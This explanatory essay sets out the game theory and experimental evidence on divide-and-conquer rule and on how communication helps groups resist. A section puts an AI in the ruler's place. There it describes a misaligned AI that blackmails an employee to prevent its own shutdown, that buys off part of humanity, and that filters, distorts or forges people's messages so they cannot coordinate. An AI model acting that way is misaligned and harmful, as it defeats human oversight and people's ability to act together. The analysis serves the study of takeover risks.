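# How AI control of communication could weaken people's ability to coordinate resistance

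## Divide-and-conquer offers and the problem of acting together

Divide and conquer is a method of holding power over people who could take that power away if they acted together. A ruler who cannot beat all opponents at once harms some of them and rewards others for not resisting. Political scientists and economists have studied the method since the 1990s, first with small mathematical models and later also with laboratory experiments. In the experiments, people resisted more often when they could talk before deciding whether to resist. Much of the communication that a real opposition relies on now passes through software, including AI systems that sort, summarise and write messages. Whoever controls those systems, or an AI system with its own aims, could weaken a resistance by interfering with what its members hear from one another.

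The method works because even a harsh ruler depends on somebody. *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform*, a 1994 working paper by the political scientist Barry Weingast, sorts citizens by how much a regime needs them. The regime cannot survive without its core constituency. Often it also needs a marginal constituency, which can bargain hard because its support tips the balance. If several groups could fill that role, however, each has to settle for less. The regime does not need its other supporters and can ignore them. Everyone else is an outsider, whom the regime usually taxes instead of courting. The outsiders may be numerous, but Weingast observes that many regimes last because their opponents are divided and cannot overcome the free-rider problem, in which each would like the regime gone but would prefer that others ran the risk of removing it.

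### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, turned this observation into a theory of why some governments respect their citizens' rights. Officials keep within limits when doing so serves their own interests, and citizens can make sure it does by reacting together to a breach. Reacting together is a coordination problem, and it is hard for citizens to solve unaided because their situations differ. The economists Cason and Mui (2012) set out a three-player version in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. A leader first decides whom to rob, if anyone. Two responders then decide, without seeing each other's choice, whether to pay the cost of a challenge. The robbery fails only if both challenge.

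In an invented example of the game, groups A and B each have 8. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not the resistance succeeds, and successful resistance cancels everything the ruler has done. In the first case, the ruler takes 3 from each group. In the second, the ruler takes 3 from B and gives 1 of it to A. This is a divide-and-conquer offer, which rewards some members of a group for not joining the others in resisting a harm.

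| What the groups do | First case: ruler takes 3 from each | Second case: ruler takes 3 from B, gives 1 to A |
|---|---|---|
| Both resist | A has 7, B has 7 | A has 7, B has 7 |
| Only A resists | A has 4, B has 5 | A has 8, B has 5 |
| Only B resists | A has 5, B has 4 | A has 9, B has 4 |
| Neither resists | A has 5, B has 5 | A has 9, B has 5 |

In the first case, let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will resist. If A submits, it ends with 5 whatever B does. If A resists, it ends with 7 if B joins and 4 if B does not, for an average of 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*. This average reaches 5 when *p* is 1/3, so 1/3 is A's resistance threshold, the lowest probability of success at which resisting is worth the risk. B's threshold is the same.

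The threshold is the cost of resisting divided by the amount the ruler is taking, here 1/3. A ruler can therefore make resistance less likely without winning anyone over, by punishing it more harshly. Raising the cost from 1 to 2 lifts the threshold to 2/3. Taking more lowers the threshold, which is 1/2 for a ruler who takes 2 from each group and 1/4 for one who takes 4.

Both groups would rather resist together and get 7 each than submit and get 5, but they may still end up with 5. If A expects B to submit, A does best to submit, and B, reasoning the same way, submits too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither side gains by changing only its own choice. In one both resist, and in the other both submit. Ending up in the worse one is a coordination failure,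 in which people do not act together although all of them would gain by it. The groups lack trust in a narrow sense. A needs to believe only that B is at least one-third likely to resist, not that B is honest or kind.

### When one side has been paid

The second case looks similar but works differently. If B resists, A ends up with 9 by standing aside and 7 by joining in. If B submits, A ends up with 9 by standing aside and 8 by resisting alone. If A cares only about its own holdings, it will stand aside either way, so assurances that B will resist make no difference. B would gain from joint resistance, which would raise its holdings from 5 to 7, but it can work out what A will do, so it submits as well. The obstacle is A's motive, and even perfect trust between the groups would only make B more certain that A will stand aside.

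This obstacle would exist even without the payment. If the ruler merely spared A, a selfish A would still stand aside, because it would have 8 by doing so and 7 by joining. The payment matters when A is not wholly selfish. Suppose A dislikes seeing B robbed and values the ruler's defeat as much as an extra 3 units of its own. By the same arithmetic as before, A's threshold is 1/3 if the ruler merely spares it and 1/2 if the ruler also pays it 1. If A's concern for B were worth only 2, the payment would raise the threshold from 1/2 to certainty, so a small bribe can cancel a moderate amount of solidarity.

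Concern for others turns the problem of motive partly back into one of trust, and Cason and Mui treat it that way. In their model, some responders care only about their own payoffs, while others resent the leader's gains enough to challenge even when it lowers their own payoff, provided they think the victim will probably challenge too. Players can't see which kind the others are, so a victim has to guess both which kind the beneficiary is and whether it will risk a challenge. Even when everyone knows that the beneficiary cares, both sides may still hold back because each expects the other to. Talk can help by letting a beneficiary signal which kind it is.

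The offer brings the ruler less than robbing both groups would, but it is safer. Taking 3 from each group brings in 6 if nobody stops it, while taking 3 from B and passing 1 to A brings in 2. If a defeated ruler gains nothing and loses nothing further, the offer is the better plan once the chance of joint resistance to robbing both groups passes 2/3. A ruler therefore has reason to make a divide-and-conquer offer when the population has solved its trust problem. Cason and Mui show that with purely selfish players and a single round, the game has three equilibria in pure strategies (those without randomised choices). The ruler either robs both groups or robs one of the two while the other goes along with it. Leaving both groups alone would produce the most wealth overall, but it is not an equilibrium.

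In the example, B could not outbid the ruler without losing money. B gains 2 from a joint resistance and A loses 2 by joining, so B could at most compensate A exactly, with nothing left over. B could offer A more if robbery destroyed wealth as well as moving it, as in Cason and Mui's version, where a victim loses 6 for every 3 that the leader gains. Even then, A would have to trust B's promise to pay later, while the ruler has already handed over the money.

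A has a more selfish reason to help if it could be a later target. Suppose there are two rounds, and A expects that the ruler will probably turn on it in the second. If A stands aside now, it gets 9 in this round, then 5 in the next if the ruler targets it and 9 if not. If A joins a resistance that is sure to succeed and permanently deters the ruler, it gets 7 now and 8 later, for a total of 15. Joining is therefore better for A if it thinks the chance of being targeted next is above 3/4. This is the reasoning behind the old warning that people who watch their neighbours being robbed will later be robbed themselves, and it gives current victims a strong interest in persuading future ones that the danger is real.

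Weingast's work put much weight on such repeated dealings, but Cason and Mui point out that the ruler can use them too. A ruler who remembers who resisted can make any beneficiary that breaks ranks the next victim, and that beneficiary will have no help if its partner is selfish. Even a beneficiary who wants the ruler stopped may therefore not take the risk. When the experimenters reshuffled the responders' labels each round, so that the leader could no longer tell who had challenged as a beneficiary, beneficiaries resisted significantly more often. This result matters for any communication channel that a ruler can read, because the ruler could use it to identify and punish sympathetic members of a favoured group.

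### Knowing that others know

In the first case, A and B each base their decision on a guess about the other, so A must also consider what B thinks A will do. Shared information may not be enough to settle these guesses.

Suppose groups A and B each learn, from separate private letters, that the palace guard will be away on Friday. A doesn't know whether B received a letter, so A may conclude that B will stay at home and decide to do the same. If instead a crier shouts the news in a market where both groups are standing in view of each other, A hears it, sees B hear it, and sees that B has noticed A hearing it. The groups learn no more about the guard than they did from the letters, but the guard's absence is now common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

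Common knowledge does not guarantee resistance. Each group could hear the crier and still expect the other to submit, since submission remains an equilibrium. Common knowledge also gives a paid-off A no reason to give up its 9. But it removes one large source of doubt, the fear that the other group has not heard, and with a threshold of only 1/3, that may be enough for the groups to resist. A ruler who cannot keep a fact secret may therefore still gain by preventing it from becoming common knowledge.

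### An AI in the ruler's place

The arithmetic does not depend on the ruler being human. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines a misaligned system as one that autonomously pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives a broader definition, drawn from the worry about AI takeover, under which a model is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant could be misaligned under the second definition but is not under the first. The narrower sense is more useful for asking who is dividing whom, so here a misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. A tyrant with an obedient AI is still a human ruler, only better equipped, and the game applies to him unchanged.

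Such a system would have reason to seek power even if power were not its final goal, because restrictions interfere with almost any goal. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* considers how a system working inside the company that built it might find compromising information about an employee and use it to sway that person's decisions. If colleagues must act together to shut the system down, pressuring one of them may be enough to prevent the shutdown.

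Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain over resources between humanity and AI. Human leverage comes from the AI's dependence on what people supply and from the damage people can do if bargaining fails. In the model, an AI that needs nothing from people and does not care about them can gain from a deal that leaves them better off than before AI only if the damage they could do, as a fraction of the AI's greatest possible output, exceeds the share of resources they need to live as well as they did before.

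Most of Mohseni's results treat humanity as a single party, so they assume the unity that a divide-and-conquer offer is meant to break. As an invented example, suppose people need a tenth of all resources to live as well as before, and two halves of humanity could each destroy 6 percent of the AI's output. Together they threaten 12 percent, which is enough to meet the condition, but neither half can meet it alone. If the AI bought off one half, the other half's threat would be too small.

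An AI has this reason to divide people only if it is strong enough to make a serious bid for power but could still lose to people who act together. The two-group game describes systems in that range. Mohseni assumes that human leverage shrinks as AI grows more capable, but allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing and so keep the AI dependent. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* raises the possibility that an AI attack could succeed against the combined forces of the entire world, in which case the AI would not need to divide anyone.

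An AI in that position might not need to pay anybody if it also handled people's messages. Communication is AI-mediated when an AI selects, alters or writes some of the messages that pass between people. The AI can interfere in three ways. Filtering means deciding which genuine messages arrive, when, and to whom. For example, B's letter saying it will resist on Friday might not reach A until Saturday. Shaping means changing how genuine messages are worded, summarised or interpreted, or advising people on how to respond. For example, a summary of B's firm promise might make B sound undecided. Faking means sending messages in the name of people who did not write them or do not exist, such as a note to A, signed by B, saying that B has decided to submit. In the first case of the example, any of these would succeed if it lowered A's estimate of the chance that B will resist to below 1/3.

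## When communication defeats a divide-and-conquer offer in theory

If the two groups can talk before they decide, A can tell B that it will resist. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk because it binds nobody and has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. B therefore needs some other reason to believe A. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, look for that reason in the speaker's interests. People act on what they hear, so a false message leads the listener into a mistake. If that mistake would hurt the speaker too, the speaker has no reason to lie.

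### When a promise to resist is believable

In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to have dinner together and must choose among several restaurants. Susan says she is going to Eatery 2. Roberto has two reasons to believe her. First, she would want him to believe this only if it were true, because sending him to the wrong place would leave her eating alone. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signalling. Second, the message is self-committing, because once Susan thinks Roberto believes it, she expects to find him at Eatery 2 and so wants to keep her word.

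Ignoring talk is always logically possible. If Roberto treats Susan's words as noise, she has no reason to choose them carefully, and then he is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd when people share a language and have no motive to mislead each other. In their account, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

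A promise to take a risk together can be hard to trust. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this problem in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), using a version of the stag hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter, who has no competition, gets 8. A hunter who promises to hunt stag will want to keep the promise if her partner believes it, because 9 is better than 8. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits would make the same promise, because she gets 8 if her partner hunts stag and only 7 otherwise. Since both hunters would say the same thing, Aumann concluded that the partner learns nothing from the promise.

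Farrell and Rabin found this argument forceful but suspected that talk would still help the hunters coordinate considerably. Farrell had earlier suggested that the effect of talk depends on when the speaker decides what to hunt. Charness (2000) quotes this suggestion in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* and tests it experimentally. If the speaker has already chosen rabbits, her promise to hunt stag is worthless. If she speaks first and decides afterwards, the promise can change her own choice, because a hunter who thinks she has persuaded her partner does best to hunt stag.

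Aumann's objection has little force in the two-group example when the ruler robs both groups. A group that submits ends up with 5 whatever the other group does, so if A means to submit, it gains nothing by luring B into resisting. Charness points out that an earlier experimental game could not test Aumann's claim directly because it had the same feature. A's promise to resist is also self-committing, since A does best to resist if B resists. B therefore has good reason to believe A.

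Small changes in how the ruler behaves can alter this. Suppose the ruler takes only 2 from A when it is busy suppressing B. A group that doesn't resist then gets 6 if the other group resists and 5 if neither does, so it has a reason to encourage a revolt that it won't join. Aumann's objection now applies, and the resistance threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Punishing everybody for one group's failed revolt has the opposite effect. If A loses an extra 1 whenever B resists alone, A would urge B to resist only if A meant to join, so its promise is easier to believe.

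Even groups that trust each other may disagree about the plan. If A announces a revolt for Friday while B announces one for Sunday, neither message settles the date. Farrell and Rabin cite a result of Rabin's that, with enough rounds of talk, each side can expect to do at least as well as it would under the other side's favourite plan, because it can always accept that plan. Those rounds take time, and a ruler can prevent them by setting a short deadline.

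### When the ruler has paid one side

Talk helps much less when the ruler robs B and pays A. If A is selfish, it still gains by standing aside, even if B believes A's promise to resist. The promise is therefore not self-committing, so Cason and Mui conclude that talk should make no difference in a single round between selfish players. Farrell and Rabin reach the same result for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by letting the other down, whatever the other does.

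With only two groups, one payment is enough to prevent joint resistance. In a larger population, the ruler has to afford enough payments to prevent it, and economists have studied a similar problem in a commercial setting. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) considers a monopoly seller who pays customers to sign contracts not to buy from any rival. A rival needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs, so the seller can keep it out by signing up so many that too few remain. Signing is like standing aside while a ruler robs one's neighbours, because each signature makes it harder for the other customers to escape the monopoly.

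In their numerical example, there are 100 customers, and the rival stays out if 90 of them sign. The monopoly price costs each customer 14 but earns the seller only 10 per customer, because it also discourages purchases that would have benefited both sides. If one unsigned customer were enough to bring the rival in, exclusion would fail, since the seller would have to pay each customer 14 to earn 10. The seller can exclude the rival only because the rival needs many unsigned customers to enter.

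Suppose first that the seller must offer everyone the same payment. If everyone signs, it can pay each customer at most 10 without losing money, but a customer whose refusal would let the rival in needs at least 14 to sign. A customer who expects at least 90 others to sign, however, can't change the outcome and is better off accepting even a payment of 1. If all 100 customers expect this, they all sign, and each ends up 13 worse off than if they had all refused. If they all expect the others to refuse, they all refuse. The seller can therefore keep the rival out only if the customers fail to coordinate on refusing.

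Communication can prevent that failure. If 11 customers agree to refuse, only 89 can sign, the rival enters, and each of the 11 gains 14 instead of 1. Their promises also pass Farrell and Rabin's checks. A customer who expects ten others to refuse wants to refuse as well, and one who secretly intends to sign gains nothing by misleading the rest, because its contract ties it to the monopoly price whether or not the others refuse. Rasmusen and colleagues judge exclusion unlikely where customers can communicate easily. They add that a seller can prevent communication with "exploding offers", which expire before customers have time to consult one another. The offer itself may also discourage refusal, since customers may infer that the seller expects it to work.

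Unequal offers can succeed even when customers talk to each other. The seller pays just enough customers to keep the rival out, giving each a little more than the 14 it stands to lose, and pays the rest nothing. This is profitable if the number of signatures needed times the loss per customer is less than the total number of customers times the seller's gain from each. If the seller needs 90 signatures, it would pay about 1,260 to gain 1,000, so the offer isn't worth making. If it needs only 60, it would pay about 840 and make a profit of about 160. The 40 unpaid customers could explain the scheme to the other 60, but the 60 would still do better by signing.

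Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston drew this distinction between equal and unequal offers sharply in a 2000 comment. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in *Naked Exclusion: Reply*, thanked them for improving the analysis and restated their view that such contracts normally cost a seller too much but can be profitable under limited conditions. In laboratory experiments, Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, found that talk reduced exclusion when offers had to be equal, but that unequal offers raised exclusion when buyers could talk.

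A seller who approaches customers publicly, one after another, can succeed where simultaneous offers would fail. Suppose again that 90 signatures are needed, and that the seller has already paid 70 customers 14 each, for a total of 980. The seller can't recover that money and still needs 20 of the remaining 30 customers. Paying 20 of them would be worthwhile, because it would cost 280 and secure monopoly profits of 300 from the 30. The next ten customers can therefore see that if they refuse, the seller will pay the last 20 instead. Since refusing would achieve nothing, they sign without payment. The seller then needs only 10 of the last 20 customers, so they have no reason to hold out either.

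The first 70 customers can reason the same way. The seller could pay all of them and still make 20, so none of them can prevent exclusion by refusing alone. Rasmusen and colleagues conclude that in this example the seller may not have to pay anybody.

A simple agreement to refuse would not be safe either. If the first ten customers all refused, exclusion would become too expensive and the seller would give up. But once nine had refused, the tenth customer's choice would decide the outcome, and the seller would profit by paying that customer slightly more than 14 to accept. The tenth customer would gain by accepting, however clearly it had promised the other nine that it would refuse.

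These results assume that everybody can see every offer. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, show that unequal offers no longer achieve exclusion if buyers can't see each other's offers and make either of two assumptions when they receive an unexpected one. A buyer might assume that the others got the offers it had expected them to get, or that the other offers have also changed to the seller's advantage. A ruler may therefore have a reason to let people know that others have taken the money.

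### What can make a paid group's promise credible

A's promise to resist can be credible if A cares about the victim. If A cares enough to prefer successful joint resistance to the bribe, it will want to keep its promise once B believes it. If A is selfish, it gets 9 whether or not B resists, so it has no reason to pretend to care.

Cason and Mui show that in this situation there is an equilibrium in which talk conveys information. A caring beneficiary says it will resist, a selfish one says it will not, and the victim resists only if the beneficiary has promised to. The victim's own message matters less, because every victim would say it will resist.

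Suppose that one group in ten cares enough to join. Without talk, B puts the chance of help at 1/10, which is below its threshold of 1/3, and submits. Knowing this, even a caring A doesn't resist. With talk, the two groups resist together whenever A cares. If half of all groups cared, B might resist without talk, but half the time it would be alone and end up with 4 instead of the 5 it would get by submitting. Talk would spare it those defeats. But if the ruler rewards A for luring B into resisting, a selfish A gains by falsely promising to join, and B can no longer tell that promise from an honest one.

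Repeated dealings can give even a selfish A a reason to resist. In Weingast's solution, as Cason and Mui describe it, each group defends the other as long as the other has always done the same. If a group stands aside even once, it loses its ally for good, and the ruler then robs both groups in every later round. With Cason and Mui's payoffs, this threat is enough to deter the ruler if the groups value the next round at more than a quarter of the present one. But endless divide-and-conquer is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Repetition can therefore supply a motive to resist, but the groups still have to coordinate on the better outcome.

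Talk can help them do so, although a victim's promise of future help is open to Aumann's objection, because B wants A's help today whether or not it plans to return the favour. Farrell and Rabin describe the same problem when two firms propose to restrict their output together, since each would like the other to cut back even if it didn't intend to do so itself. They nevertheless doubt that such talk is harmless. Antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, and they find that experiments generally support this suspicion.

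Victims could also share their gains with the people the ruler is trying to buy. In the exclusive-contract example, monopoly costs the 100 customers a total of 1,400 and earns the seller only 1,000, so the customers could always outbid the seller if they could bind themselves to share the cost. In the variant where 60 signatures are enough, the 40 unpaid customers lose a total of 560, so they could afford to offer the others much more than the seller's margin. But an unpaid customer who promises a share will later prefer to keep the money, so the customers need a court, a deposit held by someone both sides trust, or a relationship they expect to last.

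### Coalition-proof agreements

Economists have a way of predicting the outcome of free discussion without describing the conversation. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider people who can discuss their plans freely but can't make binding agreements. An agreement can then work only if no individual has a reason to break it alone, which is the ordinary test of an equilibrium. Bernheim and colleagues argue that this test is too weak, because several people might decide to break the agreement together.

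An agreement is coalition-proof if no group of people can make all its members better off by switching to another plan that would itself hold. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, explain why the new plan must hold. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who betray each other would both gain by switching to cooperation, but each would then have a reason to cheat. Because the switch would collapse, mutual betrayal is still coalition-proof.

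If the ruler robs both groups, mutual submission fails the test because A and B can switch to joint resistance. That raises each group's payoff from 5 to 7, and neither would then gain by backing out. If the ruler pays a selfish A, submission passes because any plan that includes A's resistance leaves A worse off. In the 100-customer example, exclusion fails the same test under equal offers but passes when the seller can profitably overpay just enough customers.

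This assumes a lot about free communication, namely that people who could gain from a workable plan will find one another, agree on it and carry it out. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2021) reaches a similarly strong result for people who want to coordinate but don't know exactly what the others prefer. In any equilibrium that further talk could not upset, they never fail to coordinate, and they choose the outcome they all prefer whenever there is one. If a real opposition fails to act even though a workable plan would benefit all its members, the cause may be a problem with how its members communicate.

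### What the channel has to do

Some models include an explicit assumption that the ruler can't listen in. In Cason and Mui's game, this lets a beneficiary reveal its sympathies without risk. A game in Moreno and Wooders's paper shows the value of secrecy. Retold as a story about rebels, the game has a guard who leaves one of two gates open. Two rebels each win a penny if they both go to that gate, and each lose a penny otherwise. If all three choose independently at random, the rebels succeed a quarter of the time and lose half a penny each on average. If the rebels secretly agree on a gate by tossing a coin, they succeed half the time and break even on average. If the guard overhears the result, they always lose.

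The models also rely on four rarely stated assumptions about the channel: messages arrive, they contain what the sender wrote, they come from the person they appear to come from, and the sender knows that the receiver has them.

In Cason and Mui's game, each group sends one of two messages and the other group always receives it, so B never has to interpret silence. If messages could disappear, B could not tell a caring A whose promise was lost from a selfish A that sent nothing. B will submit to be safe if it puts the chance that A will help below 1/3.

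Altered messages can stop two groups from coordinating even when both are honest and willing to resist. Changing A's "we will resist" to "we may resist" could keep B at home and leave A to fight alone. The opposite change could lead B to fight alone. Farrell and Rabin's checks can't detect either change, because they test whether the speaker had a reason to lie, and A had none.

The credibility of cheap talk depends on who is speaking. B believes A because A would gain nothing by deceiving it, whereas the ruler would gain a lot. If B can't rule out that the ruler wrote a message in A's name, it can no longer judge the message by A's interests, so even a sincere promise from A becomes less credible.

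A sender's decision depends partly on whether the sender thinks the message arrived. Susan's announcement gives her a reason to go to Eatery 2 only because she thinks Roberto heard it. Similarly, A's promise to resist gives A a reason to resist only if A believes that B received it and will act on it. If A thinks the promise probably didn't arrive, A has little more reason to resist than before sending it. B may therefore receive the promise, believe that A meant it, and still not resist because B doubts that A knows it arrived.

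## Evidence that communication helps people resist

In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, Cason and Mui (2007) had people play for money and found that leaders were more likely to leave both responders alone when the responders could communicate. Leaders did so 7 percent of the time without communication and 25 to 37 percent of the time with it, depending on whether the responders exchanged messages before or after the leader chose whom to rob. If every beneficiary cared only about its own earnings, communication should have made no difference in a single-round game.

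Cason and Mui describe the messaging procedure in their later study of repeated play, which reused some of these sessions. Once the leader had chosen, each responder privately sent the other an X or a Y to show whether the sender intended to challenge. The leader knew about the exchange but could not read it. In the instructions, which did not mention rulers or robbery, "Person 1" picked an "earnings square" and Persons 2 and 3 picked X or Y.

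If the leader robbed nobody, the leader earned 6 and each responder earned 8. A divide-and-conquer offer gave the leader 8, the beneficiary 9, and the victim 2. Robbing both responders gave the leader 12 and each responder 2. Challenging the leader cost a responder 1. If both responders challenged, the leader got nothing and each responder ended up with 7.

With these payoffs, a victim gets 2 by submitting, 7 from a successful challenge and 1 from a failed one, so its resistance threshold is only 1/6. Restraint earns the leader 6 for certain, and an unresisted offer earns 8. In a single round, the leader therefore does better on average by making an offer than by showing restraint if the chance of joint resistance is below 1/4. Robbing both responders is better than restraint if that chance is below 1/2.

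The reused sessions involved 144 students at universities in Australia and the United States. They played 50 rounds, and the experimenters randomly formed new groups after each one to keep players from building relationships. In the last 30 rounds, which exclude the period when people were still learning, leaders robbed somebody 92.5 percent of the time without communication and 75.3 percent with it. Joint resistance defeated 7.1 percent of divide-and-conquer offers without communication and 14.8 percent with it.

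Talk therefore doubled joint resistance but left it well short of the leader's break-even point. Even with talk, a leader could expect about 6.8 from an offer, against 6 from restraint. Results varied widely across the eight sessions with talk, however. In one, 43 percent of offers failed, so a leader could expect less from an offer than from restraint. In another, about 1 percent failed. Cason and Mui report that a 2010 experiment by Rigdon and Smith also found that communication reduced robbery.

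Cason and Mui also found that secrecy mattered. Leaders who could see the responders' messages used them to decide whom to rob, and the responders sent different messages as a result.

### Whose promise mattered

People's choices closely fit the theory that the beneficiary's promise is the informative one. The table shows totals for all the divide-and-conquer offers in the four versions of the game where Cason and Mui let responders send an X or a Y.

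| Who promised to resist | Offers | Offers defeated by joint resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0 (0%) |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 25 (2%) |
| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 33 (19%) |
| Both | 571 | 337 (59%) |

Victims promised to resist about 73 percent of the time and beneficiaries about 32 percent. Beneficiaries' promises were unreliable. When strangers met for a single round and both promised to resist, both resisted only 48 percent of the time. In the versions where groups stayed together, this rose to 64 to 70 percent.

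Victims nevertheless took these promises seriously. Cason and Mui estimated that, among strangers, when the victim had promised to resist, a matching promise from the beneficiary multiplied the victim's odds of challenging by about 50. For a victim who would otherwise have challenged one time in five, that raises the probability of a challenge to more than 90 percent.

Communication also prevented some hopeless challenges, in which one responder challenged without the other. These occurred in 28 to 42 percent of cases without communication and in 22 to 29 percent with it. Some victims who would have paid to resist alone learned beforehand that the other responder would not join them.

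### Talk and repeated play

In Weingast's theory, repeated dealings keep rulers in check, so Cason and Mui directly compared the effects of repetition and talk. Another 378 students played in groups that stayed together for 50 rounds, for eight rounds, or until the roll of an eight-sided die ended the match, after eight rounds on average. The results below again leave out the first 20 rounds.

| How long a group stayed together | Leader robbed somebody: no talk | Leader robbed somebody: talk | Offers defeated: no talk | Offers defeated: talk |
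|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until a die roll ended it | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Repetition without talk did no better than talk between strangers. Its best result, 67.4 percent in the 50-round groups, was not significantly different from the 75.3 percent that strangers achieved with one letter each. Combining repetition with talk worked best. Leaders robbed less often when responders could talk, however long the groups lasted, although the evidence is weaker for the eight-round groups.

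The figures for defeated offers understate how much talking helped groups that stayed together. Leaders who met joint resistance early often stopped making such offers, so many later offers came from leaders whose responders had already failed to resist. In matches ended by a die roll, responders who could talk defeated 33 percent of offers in the first three rounds and 16 percent afterwards. Talking had the largest effect in the opening round of the 50-round matches, where the rate of joint resistance was 25 percent without talk and about 81 percent with it.

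Beneficiaries who resisted took a risk. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round matches in which the leader made an offer in the first round and went on robbing people for most of the match. The leader made the beneficiary the next victim in 8 of the 9 matches where only the beneficiary had resisted that first offer, and in 10 of 13 after joint resistance. Yet in 26 of the 30 matches in which a leader tried an offer and later stopped robbing people, a beneficiary had resisted before the robbing stopped.

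Shuffling the responders' labels so that the leader could not identify them removed much of this risk. In eight-round matches, beneficiaries then challenged 30.2 percent of the time instead of 12.8 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent, even though the responders could not communicate. With communication but without shuffled labels, joint resistance reached 16 percent. The difference between 24.8 and 16 percent could be due to chance, since there were only six sessions of each kind, but hiding responders' identities clearly increased resistance a great deal.

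When responders could both talk and remember a partner's past actions, the partner's current message predicted their choices better than the partner's record did. Cason and Mui suggest that past resistance is an ambiguous sign of what someone will do next, while a message is about the current decision. Being able to communicate can therefore matter even to allies who have worked together before.

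Talk made coordination possible but not reliable. In the six sessions of 50-round matches with talk, responders defeated 89 percent of offers in the best session, 15 percent in the next best and none in the worst. Leaders robbed somebody in 10 to 94 percent of rounds, depending on the session.

### Free conversation

Responders who can send only an X or a Y can signal what they intend to do but not why. In *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), responders could write whatever they liked. Joint resistance defeated 58 percent of offers, compared with 15 percent when messages were more restricted. With the payoffs above, a leader whose offers failed 58 percent of the time would earn about 3.4 per offer, far less than the 6 from restraint.

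Free conversation lets people say more than a single message of X or Y, and it lets them go back and forth. Cason and Mui found that the freedom to write mattered more than the extra chances to state and revise an intention. In the working version of the paper, they also report that victims started writing sooner and wrote more than beneficiaries, who more often proposed submitting. Victims seem to have done most of the persuading, often meeting some reluctance.

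In a written message, a victim can give a beneficiary reasons to help, such as by appealing to fairness, warning that the leader may turn on the beneficiary next, or promising to return the favour. The comparison does not show which of these arguments worked, but it suggests a danger in condensing messages. Even an accurate summary would leave out these arguments if it reported only whether each side meant to resist, much as a message of X or Y does.

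Free-form messages have also helped people protect one another's property when no leader was trying to divide them. Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues (2016), in *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma*, studied small groups whose members could steal from each other or pay for collective protection. When members could exchange such messages, most of them put far less effort into theft, and most groups became much more productive.

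### When talk leads to better-aimed bribes

Experiments on exclusive contracts are less encouraging. In Landeo and Spier's experiment, a seller offered contracts to two buyers, and a competitor could enter the market only if both refused. When the seller had to offer both buyers the same terms, letting the buyers talk made exclusion less common. It also led the seller to offer more generous terms, so exclusion cost the seller more when it still happened.

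Unequal offers worked against buyers who could communicate, and sellers were more likely to make them to such buyers. A seller who expects two buyers to cooperate has a good reason to give one of them an overly generous deal instead of haggling with both.

Leaders in the resistance game made a similar move. Nearly half of all attempts to rob both responders came in the first ten rounds, and Cason and Mui report that joint resistance defeated 69 percent of those early attempts. At that rate, robbing both earns a leader about 3.7 on average, less than leaving everyone alone. Leaders learned quickly, and after the tenth round 95.5 percent of robberies were divide-and-conquer. How much communication helps therefore depends on whether the ruler can respond with a well-chosen bribe. The bribe was fixed at 1 in the resistance game, but Landeo and Spier's sellers could choose how much to pay, as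 a real ruler usually can.

*Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2014) tested whether a seller can cheaply exclude a competitor by offering buyers exclusive contracts one after another. Sellers who did so succeeded more often than those who approached everyone at once, but they paid much more than theory predicted. Buyers were more likely to sign when the payment was higher, even where purely selfish buyers would have signed for almost nothing, so real people seem harder to buy off than the theory assumes.

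Landeo and Spier also found that secret offers weakened the seller, as the theory of private offers predicts. Secrecy about bribes can therefore help the targets, as secrecy about their own messages does.

### Phones, social networks and protest

Field studies can show whether communication matters when the stakes are real, but the effect is harder to isolate. Cities where many people use social media also tend to have richer, younger or better educated residents, and any of these differences could affect protest.

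Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, found a way around this problem for the protests across Russia in 2011. Pavel Durov, who founded the social network VK, had studied at St Petersburg State University, and many of the network's first users were students there. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore tended to adopt VK more widely. The study compared these cities with cities that had sent students a few years earlier or later. It found that a 10 percent increase in the use of VK raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percent and the number of protesters by 19 percent.

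VK could have had this effect by spreading criticism of the government or by helping people who were already critical to organise. The evidence favours organisation. Use of VK increased support for the government and, before the protests began, reduced the number of people who said they were ready to take part. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook also had fewer protests. News can spread as well on two networks as on one, but people have more trouble arranging to meet when they are split between networks.

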